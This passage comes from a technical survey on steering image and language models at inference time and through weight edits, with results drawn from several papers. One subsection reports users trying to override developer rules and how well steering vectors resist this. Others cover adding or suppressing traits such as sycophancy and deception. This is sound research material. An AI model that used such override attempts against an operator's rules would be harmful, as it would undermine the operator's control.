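Slowdowns relative to ordinary generation are easier to compare than times in seconds, because the researchers used different GPUs. None of these methods trains the image model, yet the slowest takes 13 times as long as ordinary generation. The slowdown depends mostly on how much work the method repeats for each picture. DeRO changes the embedding once, while the slowest methods keep optimising. Korada and colleagues' method also uses gradients, but it only roughly doubles the time because it calculates them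 through the small added network rather than the whole denoiser.

Preparation can add to the computing time. Korada and colleagues' method needs 3.63 hours on one GPU for each family of related prompts. DeRO needs a language model to write example prompts, such as descriptions of bakeries with and without bread, and its reported times seem to exclude this step. A user would have to repeat the step for each new thing they wanted left out.

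Park and colleagues also list multiples of 1.3 to 2.3 for methods that edit the weights. An edited model normally does the same amount of work per picture as the original, so these figures probably include the one-off time taken to make the edit. The table also contains an error in DeRO's entry for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the multiple is given as 1.029 but the times beside it imply that DeRO made the model slightly faster.

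### Artefacts, drift and side effects

Strong corrections can damage the picture. A denoiser learns from embeddings of real captions, and a heavily shifted embedding may not resemble any of them. Vice and colleagues warn that their method can reduce image quality and produce artefacts. Sambandham and Schön found that pictures of nurses and carpenters no longer matched the profession when the correction strength was much above 3.

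Changing the activations carries the same risk. Korada and colleagues measured image quality by FID, which is lower when generated pictures are more like a reference set. Increasing the number of adjustments per denoising step from one to five hardly improved the gender balance, but raised FID from 70.5 to 88.3. Balancing gender, age and race together raised it to 87.1.

A correction can also make the picture drift from the prompt. To combine several labels, Vice and colleagues use a longer formula:

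X′ = X + S₁·(c₁ − X) + Σ S_i·(c_i − c_{i−1})

The sum starts at the second label. The first term moves the prompt towards the average caption about a man. With S₁ at 0.15, the strength used in the 20-seed experiment, this term replaces 15% of the prompt's embedding with that average, so a detailed prompt would lose some detail.

Text Embedding Steering tries to prevent drift by rewarding pictures that match the original prompt. This helped, but the results still depended on the wording. With the main template, "Photo portrait of a CEO, a person", the method improved FID on Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 259 to 226. With "a photo of a CEO", FID was 304 after the gender correction. The paper gives 275 for the unaltered model, but all the baseline figures in that comparison are identical to those for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so they may come from the wrong model. (These scores come from a different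 reference set and aren't comparable with Korada and colleagues'.)

The longer formula also helps explain why correcting one trait can disturb another. Vice and colleagues list the labels in the order man, woman, young, old, white, black, asian, and each strength after the first applies to the difference between its label and the one before it. In the formula as printed, the strength for "young" therefore pushes towards "young person" and away from "woman", and the strength for "white" pushes away from "old person". Comparing only labels for the same trait would remove this problem.

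It wouldn't remove every side effect, because the model's own directions for different traits overlap. When Sambandham and Schön corrected only gender, the race entropy for firefighters fell from 0.17 to 0.08 in FLUX and from 0.47 to 0.36 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Choosing gender and race together largely avoided this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two genders and four racial groups need eight combined vectors, and adding three age groups would raise that to 24.

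## Controlling text generation while the model runs

A prompt is a sensible first method for controlling a language model's output, because it takes minutes to write and works through any public interface. A steering vector takes more preparation and needs control over the model's activations. Sampling methods sometimes need less access to the model than a steering vector, but more computing per answer.

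### Start with a prompt

A developer writes an instruction, puts it in front of the user's request, generates a batch of answers to realistic requests, counts how many show the behaviour, and revises the instruction's wording.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tried to control the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries written by 13 models. Changing the prompt hardly affected the quality of the summaries, but it gave limited control over small models. On a sentiment scale where 0 is neutral, prompting a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to be optimistic raised the average from −0.08 to 0.27, while a steering vector raised it to 0.79. In larger models, the two methods were about equally strong.

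Prompts can also lose their effect. A user may tell the model to ignore them. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) also cites research in which models drifted during long conversations.

### Making a steering vector

A steering vector comes from two sets of examples that differ in one trait and as little else as possible. To make a model more formal, a developer could take these steps:

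1. Write instructions that ask for formal answers and others that ask for casual ones, and pair both with the same questions.
2. Have the model answer, and discard any answers that don't show the intended style.
3. Record the activations at one layer while the model processes the answers.
4. Average the activations for each style and subtract one average from the other.

The result is called a difference of means:

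v = mean(h for formal answers) − mean(h for casual answers)

Here h is the list of activations for one token. While the model writes, the software replaces h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + s·v

where s is the strength.

Suppose a layer had three activations per token instead of the thousands in a real model. Two formal answers give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), which average (3, 1, 1). Two casual answers give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), which average (1, 2, 1). The steering vector is the formal average minus the casual average, or (2, −1, 0). The third number varies between answers, perhaps because of their topics, but its average is the same for both styles, so steering doesn't change it. At a strength of 0.5, activations of (0, 2, 3) become (1, 1.5, 3).

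Researchers use very different amounts of data. Braun and colleagues used 100 pairs of texts per vector, while Subbiah and colleagues generated 5,000 answers per trait before filtering them.

The procedure fails if the model refuses to write examples of the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) classes such traits as intractable. It calls a trait natural if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering adds no more than 10 points. Scoring the unsteered model first can therefore avoid making a vector that would add little.

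### Choosing the layer and strength

Developers usually steer at a layer in the middle of the model or later, but they have to find the exact layer and strength by testing. Subbiah and colleagues first tried strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, with five questions for each combination. They kept the setting whose answers expressed the trait most strongly while scoring at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. They then tested strengths within 0.5 of that setting's strength, in steps of 0.1. The search takes little compute, at about 100 answers per trait, but with only five answers per setting, chance can affect which one is chosen.

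A strength that works well for one model may be useless for another. Subbiah and colleagues rescaled all their vectors to a length of 1, then multiplied them by 30 or 58 for a Qwen model, depending on the layer, but by only 4 or 8 for a Llama model of similar size.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on 50 behaviours. As strength increased, the target trait typically became stronger, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then weakened, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The trait probably weakened because incoherent text can't express it.

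Braun and colleagues saw this breakdown in two stages. As the steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the trait, such as good news in an optimistic summary, and then began to repeat words associated with the trait. Larger models broke down at higher strengths than smaller ones.

A vector needs less strength when combined with a matching prompt. In a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, shifting sentiment by about 0.5 took a strength of 1.5 with the vector alone but only 0.5 with the prompt added. A developer who already has a reasonably good prompt should therefore keep it and add a weak vector.

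### How steering compares with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The model has to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an ordinary request. The benchmark has four sets of 500 concepts, two for each model.

For each concept, the benchmark supplies 144 training examples, half of which contain the concept. Each steering method then answers 10 new requests at 14 strengths. Five of the requests determine the best strength, and the other five determine the score. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the request and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

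score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but a zero for any of the three makes the overall score zero. A fluent essay about the bridge therefore scores zero if it doesn't address the user's question.

Prompting had the highest average score, 0.89. LoReFT, which trains a small correction to the activations of the prompt, scored 0.74, and LoRA scored 0.62. Full fine-tuning scored 0.68, but the researchers tested it only on the smaller model and 20 concepts. The best steering vector, which required training, scored 0.54, and difference-of-means vectors scored 0.24.

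Prompting led LoReFT only on the larger model. Both scored 0.71 on the 2-billion-weight model, but on the 9-billion-weight model prompting scored 1.07 and LoReFT 0.77. Larger models are generally better at following instructions, which directly helps prompting.

The benchmark is a better guide to inserting topics than to changing tone or personality. Its concepts came from automatically generated labels, many of which describe particular words instead of broader ideas. Prompts also handle requests for a specific topic well.

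### Attempts to close the gap

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained steering vectors with gradient descent while keeping the model's weights frozen. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses pairs of answers to the same request, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the first answer more likely when the software adds the vector, and the second more likely when the software removes the vector's direction from the activations:

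h′ = h − [max(0, h·v) ÷ |v|²]·v

The product h·v measures how far the activations already point in the vector's direction. In the formality example, |v|² is 5. For the average formal activation (3, 1, 1), h·v is also 5, so the formula subtracts the whole vector and gives the casual average, (1, 2, 1). For the casual average, h·v is zero, so the formula leaves it unchanged.

In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to generate the vectors, using about 16,000 descriptions of desired behaviour. The network takes a description and the model's activations for the user's request, then produces a vector for that request.

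The table shows scores on the AxBench concepts for layer 20 of each model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| RePS steering vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| RePS LoRA adapter | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| HyperSteer, descriptions seen in training | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, new descriptions | 0.608 | 0.934 |

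HyperSteer narrowly outscored prompting only on descriptions from its training set. On descriptions that weren't in the training set, prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. HyperSteer also loses much of the simplicity of steering, because its second network is a shortened copy of the language model and has to run for each new request.

RePS vectors scored much higher than difference-of-means vectors but still lower than prompting, even on larger models. On newer Gemma models with 12 billion and 27 billion weights, RePS vectors scored 1.23 and 1.27, while prompting scored 1.49 and 1.55. Even these models are small by current standards. Braun and colleagues also found that prompting gained more from model size than steering did, so AxBench probably understates prompting's advantage on the largest models.

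Two papers from May 2026 improved on the steering results without changing the ranking. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A user can steer with the direction of a single feature. These features had averaged only 0.17 on AxBench, partly because their published labels described them poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled them using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a separate steering strength for each. The best sets of features then performed about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting.

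Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a tag, so someone who needs a particular behaviour may not find a feature for it. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for production.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained each vector and its strength together, which avoids generating hundreds of answers per vector to choose its strength. They also applied the vector to only a few tokens of the prompt. The altered values still affect the answer because the model attends to the prompt as it writes. On AxBench, these vectors outperformed trained vectors applied to every token.

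### Which behaviours respond to steering

Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
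| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The paper's explanation is that a vector can strengthen a tendency but can't supply facts. Sounding like Marie Curie requires knowledge of her life and work, which a prompt can bring up by naming her. However, the paper's results for the other categories are inconsistent. In its experiment on strength, stock characters and formatting peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower. Public figures did worst in both experiments, so that result is more reliable.

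The steered answers also scored 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted answers. If these averages include answers that were steered too strongly, they exaggerate the harm done by steering at a carefully chosen strength. Bas and Novak also steered at only one layer, which may not have suited some behaviours.

The researchers found no easy way to predict which vectors would work. Across the 50 behaviours, the size of the difference in activations between a vector's two sets of examples had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how well the vector worked.

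Subbiah and colleagues tested steering vectors for 36 writing preferences on two models. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal or informal tone worked well on both. Rhyme, screenplay format and the style of a tweet were among the least successful. A steering vector pushes every token in the same direction, which suits a formal tone, but a rhyme depends on particular words at the ends of lines.

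A vector that works on test questions may work less well on the real task. Subbiah and colleagues made and tuned their vectors with short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. Many of the vectors had much less effect when the models wrote summaries or emails, though the tweet style became stronger. Developers should therefore choose a vector's strength by testing it on the kind of text they want to produce.

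### Combining several vectors

Subbiah and colleagues found that steering for two traits at once weakened both. They tried adding the steering vectors, averaging them and applying them at different layers, but every method lowered the average trait score by at least 15 points out of 100.

The best results for trait expression came with lower coherence. On the Llama model, the method that lost the least trait expression, 16 points, scored only 56 for coherence. Averaging the vectors after scaling them to equal length raised coherence to 88 but lowered trait expression by 23 points. With four traits, most methods produced weak trait expression or none.

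Part of the loss comes from averaging, which leaves each vector with half of its original push when there are two and a quarter when there are four. Raising the strength restores the push but makes incoherent text more likely. Someone with several preferences should probably put most of them in the prompt and use steering only for one that the prompt can't achieve.

### When users try to override the instructions

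An advantage of a steering vector over a prompted instruction is that users can't remove it with anything they type, because the operator's software adds it to the model's activations whatever the prompt contains. The model receives a prompted instruction as text, along with the user's request, so a user can try to write a request that makes the model ignore the instruction.

Wu, Yu and colleagues compared prompting with RePS vectors for suppressing unwanted behaviour. In normal use, prompting worked better, scoring between 1.26 and 1.45 out of 2, while RePS vectors scored between 0.83 and 1.21. The team then had users try to override 20 rules about how to answer.

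| Model | Instruction before the request | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.774 | 0.808 or 0.557, depending on the layer |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.561 | 0.952 or 0.518, depending on the layer |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The instruction became less effective as the models grew, probably because larger models also follow the user's instructions better. The vector was much more robust than the instruction on the two largest models. On the two smallest, it was more robust only at the earlier of the two layers tested, so the paper's statement that steering was more robust on every model needs that qualification.

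Putting the developer's instruction after the user's request didn't help in this test. In another test, where users filled the prompt with examples of the rule being broken, this placement worked about as well as the vector on the 12-billion-weight model. But it also made the model more likely to reveal the instruction.

These results support steering as an extra safeguard against uncooperative users, not as a replacement for prompts in ordinary use. They come from only 20 rules and provide little evidence about attacks designed to defeat a steering vector.

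### Measured costs of steering

Adding a vector takes negligible computation, as an earlier section showed, but preparation and software delays can matter more. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* measured these two factors for its own method, AUSteer, and two older ones, ITI and SADI.

AUSteer changes at most 100 individual activations instead of adding a vector to thousands. To choose them, it compares pairs of correct and incorrect answers and counts how often each activation is higher for the correct one. It selects the activations with the most consistent differences, then scales up those that are consistently higher for correct answers and scales down those that are consistently lower.

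The table gives the times for a 9-billion-weight Gemma model on one H100 GPU.

| Method | Preparation | Answering all test questions | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | 53 min 12 s | None |
| ITI | 18 min 39 s | 59 min 29 s | 12% |
| SADI | 14 min 41 s | 55 min 5 s | 4% |
| AUSteer | 14 min 41 s | 54 min 41 s | 3% |

The roughly 15 minutes of preparation covers 6,700 pairs of examples for seven tasks, or about two minutes per task. This excludes the search for the best strength and number of activations. A quick search with 100 examples took about five more minutes for one task. For a compressed 70-billion-weight model, preparation took around 15 minutes for one task.

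AUSteer raised the Gemma model's average accuracy on five reasoning and maths tasks from 78% to 84%, but it required hundreds of questions with known answers for each task. The main comparison was with other steering methods, so it doesn't show whether the same examples would have helped more in a prompt or in fine-tuning.

### Scoring candidate tokens

Reward-guided sampling changes the choice of each token and leaves the model's activations alone. A reward model guides the choice:

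1. The language model calculates a score for every possible next token.
2. The software takes the most likely candidates, perhaps ten, and adds each one to the text so far.
3. The reward model scores the ten resulting texts.
4. The software adjusts the candidates' scores and samples one token.

The adjustment is

z′ = z + β·r

where z is the language model's score for a token, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the control. In the earlier example, "The CEO picked up" could continue with "his" or "her", with scores of 2 and 1. Adding 1 to the score for "her" makes the two words equally likely. Adding only 0.2 gives "her" a probability of 31%, which matches the share of women among American chief executives.

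A fixed bonus for "her" would be crude, because it would also affect sentences about a CEO the text has already described as a man. A reward model can take that context into account, but many reward models are trained on complete answers and may score unfinished sentences inaccurately. If β is too high, the sampler will also choose words that raise the reward score but make the text less fluent.

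Scoring candidates with a reward model can take a lot of computation. Suppose the reward model is as large as the language model and scores ten candidates at each step. Even if it caches the earlier text, it processes ten extra tokens for every token of the answer, so the total computation is about 11 times that of running the language model alone. Scoring fewer candidates or using a smaller reward model reduces the computation.

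This method doesn't require access to activations, but the developer must be able to see each candidate token's score and control which token comes next. That is easy with a downloaded model. With a closed model that provides only its top few candidates, the developer might have to send a separate request for every token, so a 300-token answer would take 300 requests.

### Keeping the best of several answers

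Best-of-N sampling works with any public interface. The software requests N complete answers from the model, scores each with a reward model or another judge, and shows the user the best one. Generating eight answers takes more than six times the original computation, as estimated in an earlier section, not counting the judging. The user also has to wait until all the answers are finished and scored.

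This method can only select behaviour that the model already produces. If a fraction q of answers shows the behaviour, the chance that at least one of N answers does is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With eight answers, the chance is 83% if q is 20%, but only 8% if q is 1%. A good prompt or a weak steering vector can help more than a larger N, because raising q from 1% to 20% improves the chance as much as generating about 180 answers instead of eight.

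Judging errors reduce the benefit further. If the quality of the answers follows a bell curve, the best of eight is on average 1.4 standard deviations better than a typical answer. But if the judge's random errors vary as much as the real quality, the answer it picks will on average be only 1.0 standard deviation better. A larger N also gives the judge more chances to pick an answer that it has overrated. For example, a judge that overrates long answers will consistently pick long ones, even when shorter ones are better.

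Correcting output bias needs a slightly different procedure, because choosing the best answer each time doesn't produce a balanced set. If the judge scores stories about female CEOs higher, almost every selected story may feature a woman. A developer who wants an even split can choose a target gender at random for each request, as with the image models in the last section, and generate stories until one matches. If only 10% of the model's stories feature female CEOs, the model will need ten attempts on average to match a female target.

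## Changing the weights without training

How developers calculate a change to a model and where they store it are separate choices. Using a steering vector doesn't require changing the weights file, but developers can often store the vector there to make its effect last. Researchers have also found formulas that rewrite much larger parts of a model without gradient descent, while others use gradient descent to produce steering vectors.

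### When steering is a weight change

A typical step inside a language model multiplies the activations h by a grid of weights W and may then add a fixed list of numbers b. This list is the bias term, which has nothing to do with output bias. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works*, a steering vector v with strength s can simply become part of it:

Wh + b + s·v = Wh + (b + s·v)

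The formality vector in the last section was (2, −1, 0). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 every time the model runs gives the same outputs as adding (1, −0.5, 0) to the bias term once and saving the file. Many models, including Llama 3, have no bias terms at this point in the network, so the operator would have to add them. The outputs differ if the operator steers only some tokens or prompts, because a bias term affects all of them.

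Fine-tuning and LoRA change the weight matrix W, so their effect depends on the input. The table compares the methods for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

| Method | What it adds to the output | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Changing every weight and the bias term | ΔW·h + Δb | 16.8 million |
| LoRA, rank 16 | BA·h | 131,072 |
| Steering vector | v | 4,096 |

Xu and colleagues also varied the strength of all three kinds of change in two language models, with 7 and 9 billion weights. Each prompt had two prepared answers, one with the desired trait and one without. They measured how much more likely the model was to give the first answer than the second, and used the combined probability of both as a sign of whether it could still do the task.

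Raising the strength at first increased the preference steadily, then had less and less effect. The combined probability of the two answers was highest near a strength of zero and fell in either direction. Turning up a LoRA adapter therefore carries much the same risk as turning up a steering vector. The combined probability is only a rough measure of task ability, though, because a model that favoured a good third answer would also score badly.

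### Training a steering vector

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector for each layer and left the original weights frozen. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, that means training 131,072 numbers, about 0.0016% of the model. They compared the vectors with full fine-tuning in four models on two sets of maths problems.

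On school arithmetic problems, the instruction-tuned Llama model scored 66% before training and 87% with either the vectors or full fine-tuning. The two methods matched less closely across 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, with the vectors doing worse than full fine-tuning in ten and better in five. The vectors' scores ranged from 7 points lower to 8 points higher, and were 1.5 points lower on average.

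The researchers argue that a vector can only amplify what the model already computes, so reinforcement learning must mostly strengthen existing skills. The results fit this view but don't prove it. Only correct answers inside a box counted, and some of the untrained models scored about 1%, so part of their improvement may have come from learning to put answers in the box.

As with a small LoRA adapter, training so few numbers saves memory and storage but leaves most of the computation.

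### What steering can copy from fine-tuning

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied the connection more closely in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. Their analysis starts with the feed-forward part of a layer, which in simplified form computes

y = W₂·m, where m = φ(W₁h)

Here φ is a fixed function that bends the values, so the output isn't simply proportional to the input. A first-order analysis considers changes so small that any product of two changes is negligible. With D for the slope of φ at the current values, the output changes by

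- W₂·D·W₁·Δh if someone steers the input h
- W₂·D·ΔW₁·h + ΔW₂·m if someone fine-tunes the weights

The steering term has the same form as the first fine-tuning term. The second fine-tuning term, ΔW₂·m, has no counterpart because steering the input acts before W₂ is applied. Steering the output y instead can supply this term, but the vector needed depends on m, which differs from token to token. A fixed vector can therefore copy only the part of the change that all inputs share.

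Steering at the very end of the layer is better still, because it acts on the layer's full output. This includes the layer's input x, which a skip connection adds to what the layer computes. In one Llama model, the feed-forward output was only 40–70% as large as the full output.

Even then, steering and fine-tuning can't fully replace each other. Suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is the part the layer computes. Fine-tuning its last weights can turn this into x + ½F(x), but can't change x, which bypasses those weights. Steering at the end of the layer can double the whole output to 2x + 2F(x), but can't scale x and F(x) separately when they point in the same direction. Getting 2x + F(x) requires halving F(x) by fine-tuning and then doubling the total by steering. This applies to a single layer with a fixed F, and fine-tuning a whole model might achieve a similar result through other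 layers.

Adila and colleagues then trained small adapters at the end of every layer in four language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. On six reasoning tests, average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, although the adapters had at most 0.04% as many weights as the model.

The researchers trained these adapters by gradient descent, and each one calculated a different vector for each input, as LoRA does, so they weren't steering vectors in the usual sense. When the researchers trained a single fixed vector per layer instead, the average score was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. They also say their adapters consistently beat LoRA, but in the 4-billion-weight Qwen model LoRA scored about 1.7 points higher on average.

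An adapter at the end of a layer also can't be merged into the layer's weights, because the skip connection carries x past all of them. The adapter therefore adds a little computation for every token, and the researchers didn't study the resulting delay in detail.

### Editing an image model with a formula

An image model's denoiser receives the prompt through its cross-attention layers. In each layer, one weight matrix turns the text embedding into keys and another turns it into values. The keys help determine which parts of the picture a word affects, and the values determine what the word contributes there.

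Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, recalculate these grids directly. The user makes a list E of concepts to edit and a list P of concepts to preserve. Each edited concept has an embedding c_i and a target output v_i*. The new grid W should make the following total as small as possible:

Σ_E |W·c_i − v_i*|² + Σ_P |W·c_j − W_old·c_j|²

The first sum measures how far the edited concepts are from their targets, and the second how far the preserved concepts have moved. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best W without any gradual search:

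W = (Σ_E v_i*·c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old·c_j·c_jᵀ) × (Σ_E c_i·c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j·c_jᵀ)⁻¹

Suppose that W and the embeddings are single numbers, and that the old W is 2. A concept with an embedding of 1 should produce 3 instead of 2, while a concept with an embedding of 2 should still produce 4. The formula gives W = (3 × 1 + 4 × 2) ÷ (1² + 2²) = 2.2. The first concept's output rises only to 2.2, and the second's drifts to 4.4. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, so W can produce both target outputs if the embeddings point in sufficiently different directions. With similar concepts, such as "doctor" and "nurse", it is harder to change one without affecting the other.

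The target depends on the purpose of the edit. To erase an artist's style, the user can set the target to the old output for "art". To balance a profession, the target is

v_i* = W_old·(c_i + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …)

where the a terms are embeddings of words such as "male" and "female" and the α terms are strengths. This is the output that the old weights would produce from a shifted embedding. The edit therefore stores in the weights the kind of shift that Vice and colleagues apply during each run, but only for the listed professions.

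Calculating the new weights takes less than a minute. Finding the right strengths takes longer, because the software has to generate test pictures, count the men and women in them with a CLIP classifier, adjust the strengths and repeat. Once a profession is within 5 percentage points of its target, the software adds it to the preserved list so that later edits don't undo the correction.

Across 35 professions, the average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 0.67 to 0.22, or from a split of about 83:17 to 61:39. The earlier formula that edited "A CEO" left a gap of 0.44. It had a general penalty for changing the weights but no list of concepts to preserve, and adding such a list reduced the gap to 0.31.

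Shen and colleagues' 384 GPU-hour training run produced almost the same reduction, from 0.67 to 0.23. But they tested professions that weren't in their training set, whereas Gandikota and colleagues tested the ones they had edited and would need another edit to cover a new profession.

Adding an adjective to the prompt can also bring a bias back, even after the model is balanced for a job title. In the original model, "person" produced 50% men and "successful person" produced 88%.

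Too many edits damage the model. Erasing 100 artists hardly changed its general image quality, with FID (lower is better) rising from 14.5 to 15.1. Erasing 500 raised FID to 72.4, even though the other 500 artists in the test set were on the preserved list.

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still includes the formula as a baseline and says it applies to any model with linear cross-attention projections. The paper also describes MACE, a hybrid method that trains a LoRA adapter for each unwanted concept and then uses a formula to combine up to 100 adapters. MACE takes much more computation than a formula alone because each concept needs its own training run.

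### Adding and subtracting fine-tuning

Another way to edit weights is to reuse a training run that someone has already paid for. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained

The user can then calculate new weights as θ + λτ, where θ is the original weights, τ is the task vector and λ is the strength. If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the task vector contains 0.03 for that weight. Adding half of the vector (λ = 0.5) gives 0.515, and subtracting all of it (λ = −1) gives 0.47. Subtraction can weaken the behaviour that the fine-tuning taught, while adding several task vectors can give one model several skills. The models must have the same architecture so that each number in the vector has a matching weight.

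This arithmetic can fail because two task vectors may change the same behaviour in conflicting ways. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) found that the crucial condition was weight disentanglement, meaning that each task vector mainly affects the model's behaviour on its own task. They strengthened this property by changing how they fine-tuned the models, but this doesn't help someone who has only a finished task vector.

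### Calculating a task vector without fine-tuning

A task vector normally requires a fine-tuned model for each behaviour. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fine-tuning with a calculation. The calculation uses a grid of weights W, the average input μ that W receives while the model processes a set of contrasting answers, and a steering vector made from those answers.

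Singular value decomposition first splits W into patterns, each with an input direction v_i, an output direction and a strength σ_i. The edit is then

ΔW = s̄·qᵀ, where q = Σ sign(μ·v_i)·σ_i·v_i

and the new weights are W + αΔW. The two factors have different jobs:

- s̄ is the steering vector scaled to a length of 1. It sets the direction in which the edit pushes the output.
- q turns each input into a single number, which sets the size of the push. The σ_i terms give more influence to inputs that W already responds to strongly, and the signs ensure that the average input doesn't get a push in the wrong direction.

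For example, suppose W triples the first of two input values and leaves the second unchanged, so its strengths are 3 and 1. If the average input is (2, −1), the signs are plus and minus, and q is (3, −1). Multiplying q by the average input gives 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 7, a strong push towards the trait. An input of (1, 3) gives 0, which is no push, and an input of (0, 1) gives −1, a weak push away from the trait. A steering vector would push all three inputs equally.

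ΔW has the same overall size as W, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An α of 0.04 makes a change 4% as large as W, which helps when layers have weights of very different sizes. The edit is rank-one, like the smallest LoRA adapter, so a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs only 8,192 new numbers.

*Steer2Edit* (2026) also turns a steering vector into rank-one edits, but it strengthens or weakens individual model components according to how each contributes to the trait. *Steer2Edit* argues that changing activations during a run complicates ordinary deployment software. Models edited by either method avoid this problem because they run like any other model.

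### How well the edits control traits

Perin and colleagues tested whether these methods could suppress three traits in Llama 3.1 8B: evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). They instructed the model to show each trait, then had another language model score the answers from 0 to 100. The table also gives accuracy, averaged over the three edits, on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems).

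| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | General knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 95.42 | 97.53 | 92.06 | 68.3% | 77.1% |
| Steering | 58.67 | 79.13 | 53.65 | 68.0% | 76.1% |
| Steer2Edit | 0.13 | 5.31 | 5.31 | 63.4% | 75.1% |
| Training-free task vector | 0.49 | 1.85 | 14.62 | 68.4% | 77.4% |
| Fine-tuned task vector | 8.59 | 26.02 | 32.29 | 67.3% | 76.1% |

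The training-free task vectors suppressed all three traits far more than steering did, without lowering scores on the two ability tests. Steer2Edit suppressed evil and sycophancy even more, but lowered the general-knowledge score by almost 5 points. In Qwen 2.5 7B, its edit against hallucination cut the general-knowledge score from 72% to 24%, about what guessing would give, and the arithmetic score from 79% to under 1%.

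In the reverse test, the researchers added the traits without any instruction to show them.

| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | General knowledge | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.00 | 17.03 | 3.60 | 68.3% | 77.1% |
| Steering | 14.06 | 61.51 | 63.86 | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Steer2Edit | 26.69 | 89.25 | 81.44 | 63.6% | 75.0% |
| Training-free task vector | 63.26 | 98.55 | 94.64 | 68.2% | 74.8% |
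| Fine-tuned task vector | 95.62 | 94.54 | 89.55 | 65.6% | 70.8% |

Fine-tuning was still much better at making Llama evil, a trait the original model didn't show at all, but the training-free version scored slightly higher on the other two traits.

The comparison probably overstates the weight edit's advantage over steering. The researchers steered at one layer but edited between 6 and 17 layers of Llama. They also chose each method's strength by how well it added a trait, then used the same strength with the sign reversed to suppress the trait, so stronger steering might have suppressed it more. But when they applied both methods at a single layer and tried a range of strengths, the weight edit still gave a better balance between trait control and general knowledge.

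The edits also improve a model's behaviour in ordinary use less than they improve its suppression scores. The edit that cut Llama's hallucination score from 97.53 to 1.85 raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, only from 37.6% to 39.2%. The starting score was high because the prompts told the model to make things up, so the edit probably did more to stop it from obeying those prompts than to make it more knowledgeable.

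Edits for different traits worked well together. Suppressing all three in Llama reduced every trait score below 2 and kept both ability scores at or above their original levels. This looks much better than the results for combining steering vectors for writing preferences, but the three traits overlap. The edit against hallucination alone cut the evil score from 95 to 26. Combining the edits also reduced the coherence of answers to the sycophancy prompts from 89 to 61 out of 100, a drop that did not show up in the ability tests. In Qwen, the three edits together reduced arithmetic accuracy from 79% to 70%.

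### What "training-free" leaves out

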